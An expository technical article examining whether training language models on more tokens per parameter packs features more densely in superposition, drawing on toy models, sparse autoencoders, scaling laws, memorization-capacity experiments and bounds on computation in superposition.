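# Data-to-parameter ratios, superposition and the difficulty of interpreting models

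## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Superposition means that a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. Interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's internal numbers what the network has learned. Superposition makes this harder because each number may help represent several features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to draw, and believed they were the first to do so unambiguously.

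Developers of language models have meanwhile been using more and more text for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. This raises two questions, and a yes to either would leave the other open. Does the extra text make superposition denser? Would denser superposition limit what researchers can recover with dictionary learning, a family of methods for separating the features?

### Features, directions and superposition

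A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model's state for one token is a list of numbers called the activation. The length of that list is the layer's width, m, so an activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space of m dimensions. The models in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) are small by current standards, with m ranging from 512 to 1,536.

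The usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in that space. If the features have strengths f₁, f₂, … and directions w₁, w₂, …, the activation is the sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … . The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There is less agreement on what should count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, then as any property that people can understand. They ended up preferring any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular.

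A neuron is a single coordinate of the activation, in layers whose design gives the coordinates a special role. In image models, some neurons carry a single feature, such as those that respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Trenton Bricken, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, described a typical example in Dwarkesh Patel's 2024 interview *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*. The neuron fires for "Chinese" but also for "fish", "trees" and the full stop in web addresses.

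According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because the model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another, so if the number of features d is larger than m, some of their directions must overlap. The overlaps can be small, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with m, but they still cause interference. Reading off feature i means measuring how far the activation points along wᵢ, and that measurement also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ.

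Sparsity keeps the interference between features tolerable. Most features are absent from most inputs (few sentences mention a dog), so the number active at once, k, is far smaller than d, and two overlapping features seldom interfere with each other. A nonlinear step after the readout can remove much of the small interference that remains. The density of superposition is d divided by m, or features per dimension.

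However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two features are stored along perpendicular axes, then rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and rotating back recovers them completely. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise by accident, from regularization or noise, even though there are enough dimensions. The number of polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence about how many features share each dimension.

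### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case of superposition in full. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise, independently of each other. Both are stored in one dimension, f₁ in the direction +1 and f₂ in the direction −1, so the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂.

One way to get the features back is to apply a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The readout is ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2. The alternative is a linear readout, a straight-line formula in h, and the best one for feature 1 is p + h/2. With p = 0.01, the two readouts compare as follows.

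| Active features | Probability | Expected inputs in 10,000 | Stored h | ReLU readout of features 1 and 2 | Best linear readout of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 9,801 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.01 |
| Feature 1 only | p(1 − p) | 99 | +1 | 1 and 0 | 0.51 |
| Feature 2 only | p(1 − p) | 99 | −1 | 0 and 1 | −0.49 |
| Both | p² | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 (wrong) | 0.01 |

The ReLU readout is wrong only in the last row, where both features fire and cancel out. This happens with probability p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the share of variance that the readout explains is R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p). This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features get rarer.

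The linear readout explains exactly half of each feature's variance, whatever p is. Half of the variation in h comes from feature 1 and half from feature 2, and the readout cannot separate them. Making the features rarer does not help, because it shrinks both halves equally.

Is sharing the dimension worth it? The alternative is to store feature 1 perfectly and always report feature 2 as absent, which costs an expected squared error of p. Sharing costs 2p², since both readouts are wrong when both features fire. At p = 0.01 that is 0.0002 against 0.01, and sharing wins whenever p is below one half. (If the alternative is allowed to guess feature 2's average instead of zero, the break-even point drops to one third.)

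The number of features per dimension is 2 throughout this example, but recovery is nearly perfect or mediocre depending on the readout and on p. The number of features per dimension therefore doesn't alone determine how much a researcher can recover, and, as Shi and colleagues point out, a poor score from a linear readout doesn't prove that the network lacks the feature.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

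In the example the two directions were given, but in a trained language model nobody knows the directions or how many there are. Dictionary learning is the attempt to estimate them from a large collection of activations. Researchers most often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network separate from the model under study. It multiplies an activation h by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a ReLU, which produces a much longer list of numbers called latents. It then approximates h as a sum of learned directions, one per latent, each multiplied by its latent's value. Training adjusts the matrices to bring this sum close to h, while a penalty on the latents, or a fixed cap on how many can be active (nonzero), keeps most of them at zero. If the model builds its activations from a few features at a time, the learned directions should resemble the feature directions. Researchers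 then look at the inputs on which a given latent is active and try to identify what they have in common.

This procedure does not guarantee that a latent matches a feature. The researcher also chooses the number of latents, called the dictionary size, in advance, so that number does not measure d. The idea behind the procedure is much older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to decades of work on sparse coding, including a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field.

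### Tokens per parameter

Tokens per parameter is the number of tokens in a model's training run, D, divided by its number of parameters, N. The most commonly quoted value, 20, dates from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find how best to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training text. Until then, most large models had been trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. According to *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026), three estimation methods each showed that model size and training text should grow at nearly the same rate, so a model with twice the parameters should get about twice the tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which followed this rule with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed the much larger Gopher.

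*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that the figure of 20 tokens per parameter came from a particular model family, tokenizer and mixture of data, and that the best ratio for current designs may differ. *Skaling* (2026) shows that the estimate also depends heavily on the formula used. When a newer set of training runs is extrapolated to a budget of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the Chinchilla formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while estimates taken more directly from the runs give 20 to 40. The rule describes how to reach a given level of prediction error with the least compute. Nobody derived it from superposition, and there is no reason to expect anything special to happen to a model's features at 20.

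Developers now deliberately go far past that ratio. Training happens once, but a popular model answers requests for months or years, so it is worth spending more to train a small model that is cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues checked 257 base models whose developers report both training tokens and parameters. Among dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion.

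The table lists some open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026. Their token and parameter counts come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table compiled from the developers' own reports. The last column divides the same token counts by active parameters.

| Model | Released | Training tokens | Parameters, total (active) | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
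| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 14 trillion | 27 billion (all) | 519 | 519 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 trillion | 109 billion (17 billion) | 367 | 2,350 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 0.6 billion (all) | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 32 billion (all) | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| Qwen3 235B | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 235 billion (22 billion) | 153 | 1,640 |
| OLMo 3 32B | November 2025 | 6 trillion | 32 billion (all) | 188 | 188 |
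| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 25 trillion | 30 billion (3.5 billion) | 833 | 7,140 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 30 | 950 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 744 billion (40 billion) | 38 | 710 |

In the Qwen3 rows, the ratio falls from 60,000 to 153 only because the models get bigger, since Alibaba used the same 36 trillion tokens for the whole family. This is common among released models and makes them awkward evidence, because comparing one at a high ratio with one at a low ratio often just means comparing a small model with a large one.

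The distinction between total and active parameters comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Whether a model falls above or below the Chinchilla ratio can depend on which count is used. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table from a research group that tracks AI development, lists Kimi K2 at 15.5 tokens per total parameter, which is below Chinchilla, and 484 per active parameter, which is 24 times Chinchilla. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used active parameters when it reported in August 2025 that the ratio had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 and that recent models stood at about 20 times the Chinchilla figure. For a question about storage, the total seems the more natural count, since a rare fact may sit in an expert that few tokens reach. But the active count is also reasonable,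 because a single activation reflects only the experts that its token passed through. Even for dense models, N depends on which parameters are included. Huang and colleagues leave out the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, which make up 55% of all parameters in their smallest model.

D normally counts every token that passes through the model, including repeats of the same text. Huang and colleagues count unique tokens separately. In the law they fit, the k-th pass over a text is worth e^(−(k−1)/R*) of a fresh one, where R* sets how fast repeats lose their value. Four passes in their 134-million-parameter models were worth between 3.0 and 3.9 fresh ones. These values measure the effect on prediction error. A second pass over a document adds no features that the first pass lacked, although *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that it can help a model memorize rare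 facts. The same book notes that two collections with equal token counts can differ in coverage and duplication. Unique tokens are the better count for the concern that more data brings more features, though they are still a rough proxy for variety.

The data-to-parameter ratios of the leading closed models are not public because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither the parameter counts nor the training-token counts of their strongest models. Bricken prefaced a 2024 discussion of GPT-4's size with "if you believe claims". Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* marks entries for such models as speculative and explains that they may rest on partial hardware information, benchmark scores or leaks. Open weights reveal the parameter count, N, but not the token count, D, which the developers of Grok-1 and Mistral Large 2 did not publish.

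### The claim under test

With these terms the claim can be put in four steps.

1. More training data exposes the model to more rare features.
2. A fixed number of parameters must hold them.
3. The model therefore packs its features more densely, with more of them per dimension.
4. Denser packing makes the features harder to recover.

Each step can fail independently of the others. More text may mostly repeat features the model already has. A network short of room can also leave out the least important features, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did when features were not sparse. The two-feature example showed that the amount of overlap need not determine how well features can be recovered.

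The steps have different origins. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the archived version of a 2024 report from Anthropic, traces the modern notion of superposition to work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. Elhage and colleagues then developed it into a theory of compression, in which a small network noisily simulates a larger and sparser one. Scherlis and colleagues treated a network's capacity as limited and argued that the less important features share it. Recent work still puts the argument in terms of width. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) takes a sparse layer of 8,192 neurons, trains an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it, and uses the result to study how polysemantic neurons arise. The compression there comes from removing neurons, not from adding data.

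Bricken connected superposition to data when Patel asked him why a bigger model learns more from the same text. In what he called "my very naive take", he said that if superposition is right, "your model is dramatically underparameterized". People in deep learning don't usually talk this way, and when Patel later repeated the claim as "overparameterized", Bricken corrected him. He explained that a model that has to predict the whole internet must compress a great deal and "take on a lot of noisy interference in doing so", whereas a bigger model can have cleaner representations. He added that superposition is in large part why networks are so hard to interpret.

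This is close to the first three steps, with model size varying and the data held fixed, but it does not include the fourth. Bricken said superposition makes individual neurons hard to read, and he immediately added that dictionary learning undoes the compression and yields "very clean features". Someone could accept everything in the Patel interview and still believe that a heavily trained model is as open to dictionary learning as any other. Concluding that features are unrecoverable because neurons are confusing requires a separate argument.

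Bricken also made a slip when he said that a model can "pack more features of the world into it than it has parameters". The claim in the toy-model paper is about dimensions, and features per dimension and tokens per parameter are different ratios with no term in common. Huang and colleagues trained their smallest network at anything from 12.5 to 1,600 tokens per parameter, a 128-fold range, but its width was always 512. Features per dimension rose over that range only if the number of features rose, and we can't tell from D/N whether it did. Parameters and width also grow at different rates. Leaving out the embeddings, the largest of their four networks has 25 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only three times the width and three times as many layers. If both are trained at the same tokens per parameter, the larger one gets 25 times as much text but has only three times as many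 dimensions in each layer to represent the features it learns.

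## How many features the data offer and the parameters can hold

The first step of the argument depends on how the number of features a model can learn from a body of text compares with the number a fixed set of parameters can store. Both can be estimated roughly, and the estimates show where the argument is sound and where it is incomplete.

### What the data offer

A few features are common and most are rare. Word frequencies follow a power law, and the simplest assumption is that feature frequencies do too. Rank the features from most to least frequent, and let the feature of rank i occur with frequency proportional to i^(−a), where a is greater than 1. The larger a is, the faster the frequencies fall. Suppose also that a model learns a feature only after r occurrences. D tokens of text contain about D·i^(−a)/ζ(a) occurrences of feature i, where ζ(a) is the constant that makes the frequencies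 add up to one. The last learnable feature is the one that occurs exactly r times, so the number of learnable features is

n = (D / (r·ζ(a)))^(1/a).

Increasing a model's training data from 20 to 2,000 tokens per parameter, with N fixed, multiplies D by 100 and therefore n by 100^(1/a), regardless of the threshold r. The table gives an example for a model with 1 billion parameters, assuming an average of one feature per token and, for illustration, r = 1,000.

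| Exponent a | Learnable at 20 tokens per parameter | Learnable at 2,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 530,000 | 38 million | 71-fold |
| 1.2 | 290,000 | 13 million | 46-fold |
| 1.24 | 220,000 | 9 million | 41-fold |
| 2 | 3,500 | 35,000 | 10-fold |

The feature counts mean little because they vary by a factor of a thousand depending on the exponent a. Their growth varies less with a and is always smaller than the growth in data. It is still large when a is near 1, so the first step of the claim looks plausible.

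But the added features are very rare. At 20 tokens per parameter, the rarest learnable feature occurs once in 20 million tokens, and at 2,000 tokens per parameter it occurs once in 2 billion. For a = 1.2, the 13 million extra features together make up about 4% of all feature occurrences. So d, the number of features, would rise 46-fold, while k, the number active at once and therefore able to interfere, would hardly change.

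### The quantization model

This calculation has precedents in research on scaling laws, which describe the regular fall in prediction error as models and training sets grow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible pieces, called quanta, which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Assuming that these frequencies follow a power law and that learning a quantum takes a threshold number of examples, they derived the same D^(1/a) growth in the number of quanta learned. They also assumed that every quantum takes up C parameters, so a network of N parameters can learn at most N/C of them.

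The slope of a scaling curve gives an estimate of a, because in this model the error left after n quanta falls as n^(−(a−1)). For Pythia, a family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of 0.083 as the parameter count grew, which implies that a is about 1.08. They also tried to observe the quanta more directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients (a gradient is the change in the parameters that would most improve a prediction). The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about 1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, which is reasonable because the same method returned about 1.1 on an artificial task where the true exponent was 1.4.

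The growth law itself did better in a controlled test with 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. As the training set size D grew from 10,000 to 5 million examples, the number of subtasks the networks learned grew roughly as D^(1/a).

Language models mostly see each text once, so the length of training limits how many subtasks they learn. The theory predicts that a subtask half as frequent takes twice as long to learn. In the experiment, learning time grew more slowly as frequency fell, in proportion to frequency to the power −0.81. With a = 1.4, a hundredfold longer run would then teach 58 times as many subtasks, where the theory predicts 27. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise notes that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast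 error falls with training steps, so the table, if anything, understates the growth.

A quantum is a piece of knowledge or a skill, not a feature, and using it may involve several feature directions or none of its own. Applying the model of quanta to features therefore requires an assumption. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) applies the frequency-ordered model to the features that sparse autoencoders are meant to find, but states that the true distribution of feature frequencies is unknown. The 2023 paper calls discreteness its riskiest assumption and concedes that quanta may depend on one another, in which case frequency alone would not determine the order of learning.

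### What the parameters can store

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information language models store by training them on biographies of invented people. They generated biographies for between 10,000 and 10 million people, choosing names, birth dates, universities, employers and other details at random, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. It was about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters and used the prediction errors on names and attributes to calculate how many bits each model had stored. When every fact appeared 1,000 times, the best models held at least 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the figure was about 1 bit per parameter, so the change at the threshold r is gradual.

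The capacity stayed near 2 bits per parameter across different depths and widths, and even without the MLP layers, which many researchers regard as the main store of facts. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits barely reduced it, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. An ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much as a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts and the same total size, although the mixture-of-experts model used only 8.8% of its parameters on each token. This supports using total parameters when estimating how much a model can store.

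Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits. They measured memorization by how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings with the model than without it. Models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters memorized small datasets completely. On larger datasets, the total stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

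The two figures may differ partly because one experiment tested facts that a model can retrieve in answer to a question, while the other tested exact strings. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats them as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and uses it to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from the knowledge they store. It also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

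At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model can store about a third of a random token per parameter. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it has 0.18 bits of storage for each training token, and at 2,000 it has 0.0018. A model trained at the Chinchilla ratio is therefore already far too small to store its training text, so it has no spare capacity for extra data to fill.

When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, the models memorized more about specific passages until the dataset exceeded their capacity. Beyond that point, the models memorized less and began to learn general patterns instead. The researchers suggest that this may happen because a network without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples.

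These experiments also don't show how many bits a feature needs. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters stores 2 billion bits. Divided among the 290,000 learnable features in the row for a = 1.2, that is about 6,900 bits each. Divided among 13 million features, it is about 150 bits each, roughly what it takes to store the attributes of three invented people. That could be ample or far too little, depending on how much of the network it takes to detect a feature and use it.

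### Representing features and computing them

A layer may only have to carry features that earlier layers produced, or it may have to compute new ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing new features requires a far larger layer than carrying existing ones. If only a few features are active at once, a layer can represent d′ of them with on the order of log d′ dimensions, because nearly perpendicular directions are so plentiful.

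For computing, they considered a simple family of tasks. The input is a set of yes-or-no features, and the task is a list of d′ pairs. For each pair, the network must output whether both features are present, an operation known as AND. A feature for the town of Paris, Texas, for instance, could be the AND of "Paris" and "Texas". The lower bound comes from counting:

1. The same d′ pairs can stand in d′! different orders, and each order is a different task.
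2. A single architecture that can perform any of these tasks needs a different setting of its parameters for each.
3. Its parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(d′!) bits, which is on the order of d′ log d′.
4. A layer of width m, built from a fixed number of m × m matrices with a fixed number of bits per entry, has on the order of m² bits.
5. Such a layer can therefore compute at most about m²/log m new features.

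A version of the bound holds even if the network is always wrong on a fixed share of the relevant inputs, as long as that share is below one half. Ignoring constants, the limit for a layer of width 4,096 is about 1.4 million features, or 340 per dimension.

Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the limit. They assign each output a small random set of neurons and connect both of that output's inputs to every neuron in the set. Each neuron subtracts 1 from its total and applies a ReLU, so it gives 1 if both inputs are on and 0 if only one is. The sets overlap, which causes some leakage between outputs, but averaging over each set and then rounding removes it. The network needs a width on the order of √d′ · log d′. The construction allows only two active inputs at a time, and the size needed grows exponentially with the number allowed.

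*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives constructions that seem at first to break the bound. The task is to compute the AND of every pair of d input features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and becomes active when at least two of them are on. To read off a pair's AND, you average the neurons connected to both inputs. For a fixed error, and ignoring logarithmic factors, a width of √d is enough, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. (The abstract gives a weaker figure, d^(2/3).) There are about d²/2 outputs, so the number of computed features grows as the fourth power of the width.

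Comparing the tasks, as Shi and colleagues do, resolves the conflict. "All pairs" is one fixed task, so the parameters need not encode which pairs or in which order. Hänni and colleagues get a lower figure for sparse circuits in general, where a network of width m can imitate a circuit of width about m^1.5.

Researchers agree less on why that figure falls short of m². *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the near-quadratic capacity in Adler and Shavit to rounding after each stage. But Shi and colleagues point out that any readout with an error below one half becomes exact once rounded, so exactness alone cannot explain the gap. All these results concern growth rates, not real layers. One logarithmic factor in the all-pairs construction is about 25 billion for a million features.

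The bound applies to trained language models only with qualifications. It is for an architecture that must be able to perform any task in the family, and a network specialized for one task may need much less. It covers yes-or-no features with very few active at once, and it is weaker when the order of the outputs does not matter. It does not limit the features that a layer only passes along, and it does not show that training finds such efficient solutions. Hänni and colleagues also prove that layers with random weights already make every pairwise AND readable, so a count of readable features can far exceed the number a network uses.

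The bound does not depend on D, the amount of training data, so the ceiling for a given layer is the same at 20 tokens per parameter as at 2,000. Adler and Shavit go further and call the number of parameters a good estimator of the number of features a network computes. Their proof supports this only as an upper limit, but if the estimate held for trained models, training a model of fixed size on more data would leave the number of features it computes roughly unchanged.

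### Why density should level off

The counting argument says that features beyond the easy capacity of a layer must squeeze in. They can also be left out. In the quantization model, leaving out is all that ever happens: the network learns its N/C most frequent quanta and none of the others. The number learned is whichever is smaller, what the data offer or what the parameters hold. The two are equal when

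D = r·ζ(a)·(N/C)^a.

Past this point, more text does not add features. The number of tokens per parameter at which a model reaches this limit depends on how many parameters each feature takes and on the model's size. For the billion-parameter model above, with a = 1.2, it is about 90 if a feature takes 1,000 parameters and about 1,400 if it takes 100. It rises with model size as N^(a−1), so a model ten times larger reaches the limit at a ratio 1.6 times higher.

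In some experiments, adding data at a fixed model size makes the model store fewer useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text, at seven junk tokens for every useful one. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models' capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold. The loss shrank to 1.3-fold when the useful facts appeared 1,000 times, and to 2-fold at 100 appearances when a special token marked the useful text, so the loss depends on how facts are presented as well as on the amount of data. On a much smaller scale, Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained a network of about 6,000 parameters to recite 50 capital cities. It recited all of them, but only 88% when it also had to learn arithmetic.

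Interference alone is little reason to drop a rare feature. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, suppose the frequencies differ, with p₁ for the first feature, already represented, and p₂ for the second. Leaving out the second feature gives an expected error of p₂, while having both share the dimension gives 2p₁p₂. Sharing is better whenever p₁ is below one half, no matter how rare the second feature is.

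In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, as Shi and colleagues summarize it, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much a quantity is concentrated in rare large values, is above 3. A yes-or-no feature present on 1% of inputs has a kurtosis of about 98, well above that threshold. But the model also drops the features that affect the error least, and a feature that almost never occurs has little effect on it. Rarity therefore makes it easier for a feature to share dimensions but also makes it more likely to be dropped. The next section uses toy networks to show which effect is stronger under particular conditions.

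Even if more training data leads a model to pack in more features per dimension, this density must eventually level off. Training lowers the average error on D tokens. As D grows, that average approaches the expected error over the whole distribution of text. The best setting of N parameters, and therefore its number of features per dimension, then depends only on the distribution, the architecture and N.

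This argument applies to the best solution, which training may approach slowly or miss. It does not establish how soon the density settles, so the density could still rise all the way from 20 to 2,000 tokens per parameter. It also assumes that the extra text comes from the same distribution. In practice, a developer who wants ten times as much text may add new languages, code or synthetic documents. Features per dimension could then rise because the data are more varied, rather than because D is larger.

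At a fixed depth, a model's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width, so 100 times as many parameters give only about 10 times as many dimensions. The next table applies the frequency law with a = 1.2 and assumes that the number of features in any one layer grows in proportion to the total. The data limit the number of features in the first three rows, and the parameters limit it in the last.

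| Change | Tokens per parameter | Features | Width | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the data | × 100 | × 46 | same | × 46 |
| 100 times the parameters | ÷ 100 | same | × 10 | ÷ 10 |
| 100 times both | same | × 46 | × 10 | × 4.6 |
| 100 times the data, parameters already full | × 100 | same | same | same |

Bricken's remark that bigger models have cleaner representations corresponds to the second row, where the data stay fixed. In the third row the bigger model is denser, although tokens per parameter are unchanged. Tokens per parameter increase by the same amount in the first and last rows, but density rises 46-fold in one and not at all in the other. To tell which row describes a real model, researchers have to hold the model fixed, vary the data and count the features.

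## Small networks trained on varying amounts of data

Researchers can check which features a small artificial network has left out, because they invent the features themselves. They have no list of the features a language model should have, so they can't check it the same way.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to squeeze d feature strengths into m numbers and then restore them. Each strength is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. With the strengths in a list x, the network computes

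h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. The model uses the same matrix to store the features and to recover them, and negative constants in b remove small interference. Training reduces the squared error Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

### Keeping, sharing and dropping features

The smallest version has two features and one dimension. Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much. They also varied the share of inputs on which each feature is active, from 100% down to 1%, and trained ten networks at each setting. The results, plotted against these two quantities, form a phase diagram with sharp boundaries between three regions: one where a feature gets its own dimension, one where it shares a dimension, and one where it is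 not represented.

You can find the approximate boundaries by comparing three choices of W. With W = [1, 0] the network keeps only the first feature, with [0, 1] only the second, and with [1, −1] it stores both in opposite directions. Let p be the probability that a feature is active and I the importance of the second feature, with the first at 1. Dropping the second feature and always guessing its average costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Storing both goes wrong only when both are active, and costs (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is therefore better than dropping the second feature when

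p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

The limit is 0.57 when the two features are equally important and 0.16 when the second is a tenth as important as the first, so both features have to be rarer before the less important one is worth storing. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the published diagrams show the solutions that training reached, which may not be the best ones.

Both features become rarer together in this example, but making only one of them rarer can have the opposite effect. Five features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, form a regular pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five less frequent, the other four moved towards it. When they made it rarer still, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the fifth feature was no longer represented. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also raises its neighbours'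 readouts, even when nothing else is active. Filtering out this interference has a drawback that outweighs the benefit of representing a very rare feature. An opposite pair avoids this drawback, which is why sharing looked worthwhile at any rarity in the earlier two-feature calculation.

To measure how much room a feature has, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

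where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and a dropped feature has D = 0. For an opposite pair, D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon the squared overlaps add up to 2.5, so D = 2/5, which corresponds to 2.5 features per dimension.

In networks with 30 dimensions and 400 equally important and equally frequent features, the features formed opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity. Doubling the width doubled the number of features represented. The density of superposition depended on how rare the features were. Adding more features of the same frequency to the data made no difference, provided there were already many more features than dimensions.

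In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) varied width and sparsity in much larger versions of the same network. With 10,000 equally frequent features, 50 of them active on average, narrow networks represented some features and dropped the rest, although all were equally useful. Above a critical width, the networks represented all of them. The number of features per dimension peaked near this width, because widening the network further adds dimensions when there are no more features to represent.

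The critical width is the width at which the loss from dropping a feature equals the loss from the interference caused by representing it. The first is the same at any width, and the second falls as the width grows. They balance at roughly k·ln(d/k), or about 265 here, up to a constant factor. This formula gives some support to the idea that more data means denser superposition. If the data contained 46 times as many features but still only 50 were active at once, the critical width would rise only 1.7-fold. A network well above this new critical width could represent all the new features, at 46 times the density.

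The formula assumes that all features are equally frequent, but the features that extra text adds are much rarer than the old ones. When Guo and colleagues made the frequencies moderately uneven, the critical width rose, and networks narrower than this tended to drop the rarest features.

These experiments varied sparsity, importance and width, but not the amount of data. Elhage and colleagues generated new random inputs throughout training, so their networks never ran out of fresh examples. Even so, a network that has trained only briefly can look more superposed than it will be later. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a re-run of the phase diagram in which networks with ample room for every feature appeared to share dimensions when the features were rare. After 8,000 training steps instead of 1,500, every feature had its own dimension and the error was close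 to zero. In the shorter run, the rare features had appeared in too few batches to be learned properly.

### Storing examples instead of features

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of T examples and varied T. Each example had 10,000 equally important features, each active with probability 0.001, so about ten were active at once. The researchers rescaled every example to length 1. The network had only two dimensions, so they could draw everything it stored. They trained it for 50,000 steps, each using the whole dataset.

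With few examples, the feature directions showed no apparent pattern, but the activations h of the training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The network had stored the examples themselves in superposition. This is a sensible use of two dimensions because only one example occurs at a time, so examples never interfere by being active together. Two examples also have only about a 1% chance of sharing a feature, which makes them easy to tell apart.

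Henighan and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension each example occupied, using the same formula as for features but with the example's activation in place of the feature direction. When the examples form a polygon with T corners, each occupies 2/T of a dimension. With 500 examples, that is 0.004 of a dimension each, or 250 examples per dimension.

With large datasets, the network instead represented five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. An activation now showed which of the five features an example contained rather than which example it was. The dimensionality of these five features was notably below 2/5, probably because the small remnants of the ignored features together contribute significantly to the denominator of the dimensionality formula.

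More data changed what was in superposition. The number of features per dimension fell about a hundredfold, from 250 to 2.5, if stored examples count as features, but rose from almost nothing to 2.5 if only general features count. Neither count fits a network that keeps adding features as the data grow. Elhage and colleagues also found the pentagon for five rare features with unlimited data.

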